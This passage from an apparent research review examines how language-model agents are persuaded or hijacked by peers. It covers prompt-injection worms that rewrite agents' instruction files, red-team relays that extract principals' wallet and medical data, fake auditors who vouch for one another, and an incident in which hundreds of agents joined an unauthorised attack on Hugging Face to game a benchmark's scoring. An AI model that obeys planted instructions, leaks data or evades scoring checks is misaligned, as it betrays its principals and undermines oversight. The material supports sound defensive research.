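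Gu and colleagues also worked out when such an outbreak dies. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a carrier infects its partner when it is the one asking, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round, which happens when newer pictures push it out of memory. A carrier asks in half of the rounds and keeps the picture for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average, so early in an outbreak

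$$R = \frac{\beta}{2\gamma}$$

The outbreak dies out if $\beta \leq 2\gamma$, which is equivalent to $R \leq 1$. Forgetting, like refusing, can therefore stop an outbreak.

The picture is weak evidence of credulity because its altered pixels made the memory system select it and made the model produce harmful text, regardless of whether the agents trusted its source. All the agents also ran the same model, so a picture that worked on one worked on nearly all of them.

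Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed a similar effect with text. Their malicious prompts copied themselves from agent to agent, even when the agents didn't share all of their communications. Text is a closer test of credulity, because the recipient has to act on something it could in principle read and reject. The clearest evidence comes from undisguised requests.

### A plain request on a live platform

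Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks of this kind on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human principal and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a variant of GPT-5. The agents could post on a forum, send direct messages, trade goods and vote on one another's posts. A timer activated them every few minutes, and they had been interacting for weeks before the tests.

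In the first test, a researcher sent one agent a message that looked like a relay game. It asked the agent to send back private data about its principal's wallet and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one gave up the data and passed the message on. It then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used over 100 model calls, which the agents' principals had to pay for.

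Each carrier forwarded the message to only one other agent, so $k$ was 1 and $R$ couldn't exceed 1. The chain could continue only as long as nearly every agent complied. If each agent had a 60% chance of complying, all six would have complied less than 5% of the time, so the probability for this message was probably higher than 60%. This estimate assumes that the six decisions were independent and that the chain was typical of the researchers' attempts. Microsoft Research reports the chain as a case study and gives no success rate.

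Even so, the relay is much better evidence of credulity than the altered picture. The sender asked for private data in plain language and gave no reason for needing it beyond a game. But the test didn't include a person making the same request, so it can't show that the agents trusted a peer more than they would have trusted a human stranger.

In a second test, the attacker told one agent that it was the "onboarding buddy" of another agent and should find out about that agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire rather than simply forwarding the request, and over five messages the second agent disclosed its principal's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and a disability accommodation. The first agent then reported all of this to the attacker.

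After the first step, nothing in the conversation pointed to the attacker. Relaying had removed signs that could have exposed the attack, as in the malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues. The second agent received a polite request from a real colleague, and the only remaining warning sign was that the request went beyond what an onboarding buddy needs to know.

### A false accusation

Agents that are too credulous toward one peer can become suspicious of another as a result. In a third test, the researchers induced an agent to falsely claim on the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They also prompted a few other agents to vote for the post and comment on it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The accusing agent wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 agents wrote 191.

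Some agents invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been looking for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. A comment doesn't prove belief, and the researchers had planted some of the support, so the number of comments overstates how many agents were persuaded on their own. But the agents that invented evidence went further than accepting an unsupported claim and gave later readers new reasons to accept it.

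The commenters trusted the accuser too much and, as a result, were too suspicious of the accused. A generally suspicious agent should also have doubted the accuser, who offered no evidence. But an agent with a low threshold for inferring malice would be quick to believe an accusation, so the thread could also fit the over-suspicion hypothesis. Spreading false praise of the same agent would help distinguish the two explanations. If the praise spread equally well, the agents would be credulous about whatever their peers post. If only accusations spread, they would be especially ready to believe in malice.

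### Three auditors who vouched for one another

In a fourth test, the researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names and had each one ask agents about the same invented audit. Each message named the other two accounts as independent auditors who could confirm the request. Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been in private contact with, a summary of each conversation, and message times and counts. Another added text from the attacker to its own system prompt.

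These agents were trying to be careful, but they misjudged the evidence. Suppose a message from an auditor is five times as likely if the audit is real as if it is fake. Three independent messages would together favour a real audit by a factor of $5^3 = 125$. If one person controls all three accounts, the second and third messages add almost nothing, because someone who can send one can easily send three. The factor is then about 5, but the agents acted as if it were closer to 125.

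The two Claude agents in *Agents of Chaos* made a similar mistake when they checked a story about a stolen account by asking whoever controlled that account. In both cases, teaching the agent which confirmations are independent would help more than making it more suspicious. If a more suspicious agent had asked the fake auditors for further confirmation, they would have provided it.

Some agents refused the auditors. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the approach social engineering by consensus. Microsoft Research also saw a few agents become more careful over time without anyone telling them to. One began to post regular warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the most popular posts on the platform. Other agents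 later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

The manifesto and the relay message both spread because agents adopt what their peers write. In the model, one widely read post can lower $p$ for many agents at once. The case studies don't measure how much $p$ fell, or whether the agents that adopted the manifesto also refused honest requests more often.

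### A message that rewrites an agent's instructions

A forwarded message is a greater threat if the recipient retains it after the conversation ends. In *AgentWorm* (originally ClawWorm), Zhang, Wei and colleagues (March 2026) tested messages that persuade an agent to add them to its permanent instructions. They tested the attack on OpenClaw, the framework that *Agents of Chaos* used. An OpenClaw agent loads a set of instruction files whenever it starts, so anything in those files carries the authority of the agent's owner.

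Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the agent wrote the malicious instructions into its file, carried them out after a restart, and then passed them on in reply to a routine message. The instructions could arrive in a direct message from an infected peer, on a web page that the peer recommended, or in a skill package, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of these three routes, three kinds of harmful action, and five models, or 2,250 trials in all. The table shows the share that succeeded.

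| Model | Direct message | Web page | Skill package | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 66% | 91% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 73% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 39% | 90% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 39% | 42% | 87% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31% | 37% | 53% | 40% |

The direct message is the best test of credulity toward a peer, and the models' acceptance rates on it differ by a factor of three. Minimax-M2.5 accepted the instructions almost every time, while Kimi-K2.5 rejected them in about two trials out of three. Even with the same attack and framework, the models vary too much to support a single conclusion about language-model agents.

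GLM-5 accepted 39% of the direct messages in which a peer asked it to change its instruction file, but 90% of the skill packages whose installation guides called for the same change. The researchers had installed the packages in advance, and agents normally follow the setup steps for a new add-on, so this route probably tests obedience to those steps more than trust in the peer that recommended the packages.

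Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack's success didn't depend on what the malicious instructions did, which is true of Minimax-M2.5 but not of GLM-5. Direct messages to Minimax-M2.5 succeeded 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the harmful action. GLM-5 accepted 62% of the direct messages with one kind of harmful action and 16% of those with another, so some models evidently judged the content as well as the sender.

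In the examples that the researchers traced, the agents reasoned that a peer had asked for a legitimate update and made it, without recognizing the attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the way OpenClaw presents text to the model. Messages from strangers enter the same context as the owner's instructions, and nothing forces the model to treat them differently. This failure to tell them apart would affect messages from humans too. The trials did not include human senders, so they don't measure whether agents place special trust in other AI systems. They also had no honest peers proposing harmless updates, so they don't measure what would be lost if agents refused more such requests.

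Repeated attempts also raised the attacker's success rate. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, with up to eight exchanges in each. The first attempt succeeded in 22% of trials against Kimi-K2.5 and 48% against GLM-5. With all three attempts, the rates rose to 40% and 56%. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have reached 53% and 86%, so an agent that refused once was more likely than average to refuse again. Even so, an agent's first answer overstates how well it will resist a peer that keeps asking.

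### From success rates to spread

The attack has three stages, so obeying and relaying can be measured separately. Kimi-K2.5 saved the instructions in 65% of trials, carried out the harmful action in 48% and passed the message on in 55%. In some trials it blocked the harmful command but still sent the instructions to other agents. A test that measures only direct damage would miss these trials, even though the agent helped the attack spread.

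Zhang and colleagues estimate $R$ by multiplying the overall success rate by an assumed five contacts per round. This gives 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. With five contacts, growth requires a success rate above 20%, and even Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, is at twice that rate.

The success rates were measured, but the five contacts are an assumption. The test conditions also favoured the attacker, because the agents communicated through a quiet channel with no people in it. In a real channel, other messages would compete for the agent's attention and a human might step in, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If real success rates were a quarter of the measured ones, $R$ would be 1.05 for Minimax-M2.5 and 0.5 for Kimi-K2.5. Growth requires an $R$ above 1, which Minimax-M2.5 would barely reach and Kimi-K2.5 would fall well below.

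However, an agent that has changed its own instructions may contact far more than five others. In all 90 further trials, the malicious instructions were still in the file after five restarts. The agent repeats the message in each conversation until somebody cleans the file, which raises $k$. Zhang and colleagues projected the spread through 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. If people cleaned 5% of infected agents per round, about 95% or more of the network would be infected in the long run, depending on the model. If they cleaned half per round, 37% to 58% would still be infected. These projections assume five contacts per agent and are based on tests run under favourable conditions.

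The instructions also became vaguer and less commanding each time an agent retold them, so that a coordinator's directive ended up as a suggestion from a peer. In 30 chains of up to five steps, instructions sent as direct messages lasted 3.0 steps on average, compared with 4.8 for skill packages, which agents share as unaltered files. Spread slowed as the tone of authority faded, which suggests that agents were deferring partly to apparent rank, as in the role-playing experiment by Vijjini and colleagues.

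Because $R$ is a product, a defence can work by lowering either factor. The four defences in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), for example, reduced the success rate of prompt injection in a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%.

### Taking over another agent's plan

The harmful messages discussed so far came from an attacker. In September 2026, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent studied what could happen without one. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes three processes: an agent starts to misbehave by accident, other agents adopt its plan, and some of them recover. The paper's model of the second process has the same form as $R = k \times p$, where $k$ is the number of agents that receive the plan before its carrier recovers or someone stops it.

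Rare accidents are enough to start an outbreak in a large system. If each of 20,000 independent decisions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, there is an 86% chance that at least one does. What happens after that depends on $R$, and making accidents rarer does not change $R$.

To measure how readily agents adopt a harmful plan, Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios in areas such as finance, medical communication and network security. Each model faced every scenario in three forms: an ordinary task, a direct request for a prohibited action, and a history in which an agent had accepted that request, looked up the relevant facts and prepared the action without carrying it out. After the history, the model received one new instruction, "Continue". A version of Qwen with weakened safety training produced the histories. The researchers counted harm only if the tested model itself carried out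 the action.

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

All four models did more harm when they inherited the work than when someone asked for it directly. In 25 of the 80 pairs of runs, only the run with the inherited history ended in harm, while in 2 pairs only the run with the direct request did. Each model ran each scenario only once, so the rates for single models are rough, but the overall direction is clear. A model that accessed GPT-5.5 through a third party showed the same pattern under a slightly different format. It caused harm in 4 of 19 runs with direct requests and 10 of 19 with inherited histories.

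The test presented the history as the model's own earlier work, so it didn't compare a user with a peer. The model could also have read the word "Continue" as approval from whoever was in charge. The result therefore shows that models are reluctant to abandon a harmful task that seems to be under way, not that they trust other agents. It applies most directly to systems in which one agent hands its full working history to the next, and less directly to those in which agents exchange messages.

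A follow-up with shortened histories supports this reading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm when it received the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a history, but caused harm in 85% of scenarios when it received all of it, including the prepared action. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm after six of the 22 shortened histories that ended in a complete action, and after none of the 38 that broke off in the middle of text. A ready-made next step seems to have mattered more than trust in the earlier agent's judgement. If the models had simply trusted that judgement, a long account of the agent's reasoning should have had some effect too.

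The harm rates also can't be used as estimates of $p$, because carrying out an action is different from passing the plan on. Wu and colleagues say they have not shown a self-sustaining outbreak. They designed the study partly to explain an incident in which many agents joined a harmful plan.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit particular software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Roughly 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that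 hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the participants ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon took part. These agents had already chosen to stay on an unauthorised board and work with others there, so the rate is likely to be much lower for an agent that came across the same messages by chance. The board also let one post reach hundreds of readers, which makes $k$ large, so messages can spread even when $p$ is low.

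The agents had a strong reason to cooperate that didn't depend on trusting anyone. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to trick the program that would score them. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scoring worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to many of them and were generally inclined to help their peers.

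These agents mostly understood what their peers wanted and took part anyway, whereas a merely credulous agent would have been mistaken about its peers' aims. They also responded to evidence, since hundreds of them switched to the attack only after a second agent had reproduced the first agent's method. Training them to doubt their peers' honesty would probably have changed little, because the peers were open about the plan.

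A shared goal doesn't explain everything, however. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents agreed, for the benefit of the group, to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the benchmark. Recruiters often approached agents that had little budget left and sometimes told them they had nothing to lose, so the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. But these agents gave their peers' requests a great deal of weight.

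Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain their behaviour, though the investigation did not pursue this. If so, this was close to instructed deference, with training in place of a system prompt. The peers had no authority to order an attack, and the possible harm was large, so the agents obeyed more readily than the stakes warranted. This meets the definition of credulity, even though most of the agents understood what they were doing.

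One could separate the two explanations by showing the same messages to agents with solvable tasks and nothing to gain from the attack. If they still joined, deference to peers would be the better explanation, and if they refused, the shared goal would be. The investigators couldn't run this test because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

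The best sign of credulity in the incident may be the agents' mistaken belief that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer by the wrong method. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agent that founded the board told a newcomer about the supposed check, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of agents to get around it. Much of the board's work over the next few days went into defeating it. The belief wasn't baseless, though, because it came from the benchmark's published description, and other agents could have reached it without being told.

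## Changing beliefs under another model's arguments

Credulity is harder to measure in an agent's beliefs than in its actions, because peers are sometimes right and an agent that never accepted their claims would make mistakes. Running malware for a peer is always a failure, but giving up an answer because a peer argued against it is a failure only if the answer was correct.

### Two rates and the difference between them

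Suppose a model answers a question and another speaker argues for a different answer. Let $a$ be the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer when given a false argument, and $b$ the rate at which it adopts a correct answer when given a true one. The difference $b - a$ is a simple measure of how well the model discriminates between true and false arguments. *RefusalBench* applies the same calculation, Youden's J, to refusals. Three hypothetical models show why both rates are needed.

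| Model | $a$ | $b$ | $b - a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pliable | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Discerning | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Stubborn | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

The stubborn model would score best on a test with only false arguments, even though it also rejects nine in ten sound corrections. If the test had only true arguments, the pliable and discerning models would be indistinguishable.

Whether a model gains from listening also depends on who is talking to it. If a share $q$ of the challenges it receives are right, the average change in its correct answers per challenge is

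$$q\,b - (1 - q)\,a$$

which is positive when $q > a/(a + b)$. The discerning model gains if more than 20% of challenges are right, the stubborn model if more than 33% are, and the pliable model only if more than 47% are. If just 10% are right, even the discerning model loses ten correct answers for every hundred challenges. Against a peer that always lies, only $a$ matters.

The two rates come from different questions, because the model has to start out right on one set and wrong on the other. A model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong, so they may be easier to change regardless of the argument's quality. A positive $b - a$ therefore does not prove that a model can recognise a good argument.

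### Correction and deception in nine models

Tan, Chin and colleagues measured both rates in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), using a test called DuET-PD. The questions were multiple-choice and came from MMLU-Pro, which covers professional and academic knowledge, and SALAD-Bench, which covers safety topics such as misinformation and toxicity. After answering, a model received three successive messages, which argued for a plausible wrong answer if it had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The messages came in seven versions. All of them asserted an answer, and six added an appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authority or emotion. The table shows how often models had changed their answers after the third message, averaged over the seven versions. Differences in the table are calculated from unrounded figures.

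| Model | Knowledge: $a$ | $b$ | $b - a$ | Safety: $a$ | $b$ | $b - a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% | 34 | 12% | 26% | 14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 96% | 25 | 24% | 64% | 39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 95% | 9 | 27% | 61% | 34 |
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 85% | 17 | 44% | 33% | −11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 98% | 8 | 75% | 66% | −9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73% | 88% | 15 | 46% | 28% | −17 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 83% | 95% | 11 | 67% | 48% | −19 |
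| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 98% | 3 | 81% | 91% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99% | 2 | 94% | 72% | −23 |

In the best-known result, Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as keeping its correct stance in only 27.32% of cases on MMLU-Pro. That figure is a share of all the questions, including those GPT-4o got wrong at the start. Its accuracy fell from 55.85% to 27.32%, so it kept 48.92% of its correct answers. Losing about half of them is still a poor result, but GPT-4o also accepted 85% of corrections and had the largest $b - a$ on the knowledge questions. The small Llama models, by contrast, adopted almost any answer the messages proposed.

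On the safety questions, GPT-4o was closer to the stubborn model and accepted only about a quarter of corrections. That rate is based on only about 70 questions that it initially got wrong, and some of their official answers may be debatable. Five of the seven open models had a negative $b - a$, meaning that they abandoned correct answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. They may have found false arguments more persuasive, or they may have held their wrong answers on safety more firmly than their right ones.

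Tan and colleagues also report that newer open models are more gullible than their predecessors on safety questions. In two of their three comparisons, however, both rates rose by similar amounts. From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, $a$ rose by 31 points and $b$ by 33, and from Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, $a$ rose by 21 points and $b$ by 20. The newer Qwen and Mistral models changed their minds more readily but were no worse at telling when they should. Only the newer Llama got worse on both counts.

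Better arguments didn't help models tell true answers from false ones either. With the two OpenAI models, appeals to evidence were more persuasive than repetition alone, but they raised acceptance of false answers slightly more (8.7 points) than true ones (7.7 points). The open models gave up 76% of their correct answers when the messages simply repeated a wrong one.

Training made more difference. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to resist false arguments, $a$ on safety questions fell from 94% to under 1%, but $b$ also fell, from 72% to 1%. When they also trained it to accept true arguments, $a$ fell to 14% and $b$ stayed at 70%. The gain was much smaller on knowledge questions, where $a$ was still 74%. Models can therefore be trained, to some extent, to tell true arguments from false ones, at least when the arguments resemble those in the training data.

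GPT-4o mini wrote most of the persuasive messages, but the tested model received them as ordinary conversation turns, and the standard wording didn't identify the speaker as an AI. The results therefore show how readily text can change a model's answer, but not that models give other agents special trust.

### Do larger or reasoning models resist better?

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (January 2026), Huang, Kwak and An found that larger models did not reliably resist arguments better than smaller ones. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then argued against the models' correct answers for up to four turns. They measured robustness as the share of questions on which a model did not change a right answer to a wrong one. The table gives average robustness across the three subjects, before the researchers added any special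 persuasive tactics.

| Model | Robustness |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% |

The smallest model changed its beliefs almost immediately, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen resisted persuasion better than the version ten times its size. Average robustness was lowest on medical questions, at 18%. Asking models to state their confidence made them change their beliefs sooner.

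Robustness is roughly 100% minus $a$, and the study didn't measure $b$. This omission matters most for the training experiment, in which GPT-4o mini reached a robustness of 98.6% after fine-tuning on examples of manipulation. The resistance-only training by Tan and colleagues showed that a model that had learned never to change its mind would score at least as well.

GPT-4o wrote the arguments, but Huang and colleagues did not compare AI speakers with human ones. Their closest test was a variant with a note presenting the source as a member of the model's own group ("one of us"). If models trusted their own kind more, the note should have weakened their resistance. It weakened resistance by 3.5 to 5 points in three models but strengthened it in the other three, by 19 points for Mistral.

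Reasoning before answering seems to make models somewhat harder to mislead. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another, some of which could run with or without a reasoning phase. In most pairings, weaker models were easier to persuade, and the persuader's ability made little difference. On factual questions that the target had answered correctly, turning on the target's reasoning reduced wrongful persuasion by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The reduction was 10.4 points when the persuader sent its reasoning along with its argument.

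Sending the persuader's reasoning to the target raised persuasion by about 21 points on average, twice as much as the target's own reasoning lowered it. Reasoning can therefore help the persuader more than it protects the target.

Much of the persuader's advantage came from length. In one comparison, the persuader succeeded 46.3% of the time without its reasoning and 65.8% with it. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with other text.

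| Text added to the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding provides no evidence for any answer, so a model persuaded by it is clearly making a mistake. The targets did give some weight to content, since another model's reasoning, which could contradict the argument, made persuasion less likely. But agents routinely send each other long outputs, and a wrong answer may gain credibility just because it comes with a lot of text.

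Zhao and colleagues used real models as both speaker and target, but varied the argument and not what the target was told about the speaker. Their experiment therefore can't distinguish trust in another AI from a tendency to be persuaded by long messages.

### Newer models and the limits of asking for evidence

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, the version that reasons more. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way four times, which removes some of the uncertainty that could inflate $b - a$. Simulated users then pushed for a different answer without giving reasons. They disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated themselves or cited a textbook without quoting it.

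The study measures discrimination with a statistic called $d'$:

$$d' = z(b) - z(a)$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The measure $d'$ assumes that a model changes its answer when its confidence that the speaker is right passes a threshold. Moving that threshold then changes $a$ and $b$ but not $d'$. The simpler $b - a$ shrinks when both rates are near 0% or both are near 100%. The invented pliable and stubborn models have nearly the same $d'$ (0.32 and 0.36), which suggests that they differ mostly in their thresholds. The discerning model has a $d'$ of 1.68.

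The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, close to the discerning model. They gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations under any kind of pressure. The other models did much worse.

| Model | Gave in to a wrong user |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | at most 25% |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53–81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 55–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% |

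The ranges cover the different kinds of pressure. When the user was right, every model except the GPT-6 pair accepted the correction at least 79% of the time, so a high $b$ did not indicate good judgement. Llama changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to check again, so the pressure caused the changes, not rechecking the question.

Five models conceded more readily when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, and four became worse at telling whether the user was right. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that knew the literature could have used the citation as a clue. Instead, the models seem to have been swayed by the mere form of a reference, which a hostile agent can easily fabricate.

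More forceful wording had little further effect, except that it made the GPT-6 models less likely to concede. Models were generally most likely to concede at the first challenge, as Tan and colleagues also found.

Basta and colleagues then told Llama, GPT-6 Luna and the smallest Ministral to change an answer only if the change survived a fresh check. Under a claim of expertise, this instruction cut Llama's $a$ from 97% to 11%, but it also cut $b$ from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna conceded less readily to every peer, with no improvement in discrimination, and the small Ministral barely changed. A warning in the prompt mostly moves the threshold for conceding, so it can protect an agent from a lying peer only by making it reject some honest ones too.

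A second experiment measured obeying separately from believing. The same models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, even though Llama would give up nearly any correct answer under pressure. These five also carried out at least 98% of verified requests.

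This is likely because the rule gave the agent something to check. The agent only had to read the system message to decide whether to change the address, however persistent the user was and whatever rank they claimed. When an answer was disputed, it had to judge whether the claim was true. Credulity about facts may therefore do little harm when an action depends on a reliable check, but much more when an agent's beliefs determine what it does.

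The smaller models were less dependable. Ministral 3B changed the address without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B rarely did so, but it refused half of the verified users and falsely told another fifth that it had made the change.

The speaker in both experiments was a user, so the results don't measure trust in other agents. They are still the best evidence here on how well recent models weigh a challenge. They also suggest that results from GPT-4o and small open models shouldn't be applied to the strongest current systems without new tests.

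### Friendly conversation and unchanged arguments

Neither $a$ nor $b$ can be calculated for a question that has no agreed answer. One alternative is to test whether something irrelevant changes the model's answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) applies this test to models acting as judges. It uses court cases on which real judges disagreed and examines how much the verdict depends on the advocate's skill. A good judge has to be open to persuasion but shouldn't side with the better speaker regardless of the merits.

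Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tested something even less relevant to the merits, namely whether the speaker had been friendly beforehand. They paired copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3) and tried to build trust in three ways:

- The persuader made small talk with the target for three turns.
- The researchers inserted a prewritten friendly conversation, for example between podcast partners or gaming friends.
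- The target's system prompt described a relationship of trust, with or without small talk.

They then measured trust by giving the target a psychological questionnaire about trust in a partner, having it play investment games for sums of up to $100,000, and trying to change its mind on contentious questions. These included whether the moon has an atmosphere and which of two politicians had done more good. Each model wrote one challenge per question when it was the persuader, and the researchers reused that challenge in every condition.

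All three approaches made persuasion easier on average. On the yes-or-no questions, small talk raised the persuasion rate by 16 to 18 percentage points, depending on its style, and the prewritten conversations raised it by 9 to 16. A system prompt combined with small talk raised it by 17 to 25. The effects were smaller on the questions about politicians.

Changing an answer about the moon because of small talk about digital art is a good example of credulity, since the small talk contains no evidence about the moon. The longer conversation may account for some of the effect, because the comparison condition had no earlier conversation, friendly or neutral. But conversation length can't explain why system prompts worked without any small talk.

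However, several of those prompts went beyond describing a relationship and encouraged the target to defer. One told the target that it was open to persuasion, and another that it was learning from a more experienced model and wanted to grow from its perspective. A target that defers under such a prompt is partly following instructions, like the agents in the malware experiment whose operator had told them to serve callers.

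Most targets in the small-talk and prewritten conditions were not told that they were talking to an AI. Their partner's messages arrived in the same form as a user's. One system prompt contained only the sentence "You are talking to another LLM." Used alone, it raised persuasion by 1.2 points on the yes-or-no questions and 1.1 points on the questions about politicians. Adding it to small talk also made almost no difference.

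| Condition | Yes-or-no questions | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Told only that the speaker is an AI | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Small talk, speaker not identified | +17.4 | +7.9 |
| Small talk, told that the speaker is an AI | +16.9 | +8.5 |

Buyl and colleagues conclude that models need to be told about a specific relationship before they trust a partner, and that knowing the partner is an AI isn't enough. This counts against the idea that models especially trust AI systems, at least for these three models from 2024 and 2025. It counts equally against the idea that models are too suspicious of other AI systems, since suspicious models would be persuaded less. Experiments that vary only the speaker's label test both possibilities more directly.

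Models' stated trust was a poor guide to their behavior. Small talk raised GPT-4o's and Gemini's stated faith in their partners, but it hardly changed DeepSeek's answers, even though it made DeepSeek much easier to persuade. Across 24 versions of the trust-building methods, Buyl and colleagues found correlations between questionnaire scores and persuasion ranging from −0.34 to 0.13, which are hard to distinguish from no relationship in such a small sample. Stated faith was clearly negatively correlated with the amounts invested in the medium-stakes games (−0.54).

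Developers therefore can't assess an agent's credulity by asking how much it trusts its peers. Behaviour in one setting also may not predict behaviour in another, since DeepSeek became easier to persuade after small talk but invested less when the stakes were high.

### Bargaining with strange arguments

In a negotiation, accepting a bad argument costs money. Microsoft built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace to study agents that buy and sell. Huang, Payne and colleagues report in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that prompt injection in the original market worked well against smaller models such as GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune.

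Their follow-up tested whether stronger models would also withstand arguments that human testers were unlikely to think of. The researchers had a model generate about 30,000 bargaining strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, some on relevant subjects such as negotiation and others on seemingly irrelevant ones such as Soviet history. A buyer might cite a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price of beans, or claim that a mathematical fault in its wallet prevented it from paying more than $3.

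The market had one buyer and one seller. The seller valued its coffee beans at $4 each and the buyer valued them at $8, so any price in between benefited both. When GPT-5 bargained with itself 1,000 times without special strategies, every outcome was within that range. With the strange strategies, sellers sometimes accepted less than $4.

| Seller | Negotiations ending in a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
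| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The gap between the small model and the others is large. Huang and colleagues at Microsoft say the strategies "consistently compromised even frontier models", but GPT-5 took a loss in only one of every 200 negotiations. That is good discrimination compared with the other results in this section, though an attacker could beat the average by keeping only the strategies that work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the original attacks, but the follow-up gives no loss rate for it, so we don't know whether it would resist these.

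Belief alone also can't explain some of the losses. A seller that values the beans at $4 should walk away if it believes the buyer can't pay more than $3. A seller that sells anyway has gone along with the buyer's framing and lost sight of its own interest, which more doubt about the facts would not necessarily prevent. By contrast, a seller that believed a false claim that a climate crisis will make the beans worthless would have a reason to take a low price.

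The experiment didn't vary what sellers were told about the buyer. A buyer that talks about its payment algorithm sounds like a machine, but a seller could accept the same story from a person. The Microsoft researchers cite a case from the *Wall Street Journal* in which journalists talked an AI vending-machine operator into giving away snacks by inventing business reasons and showing it fabricated documents.

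## Evidence that models are warier of AI agents than of people

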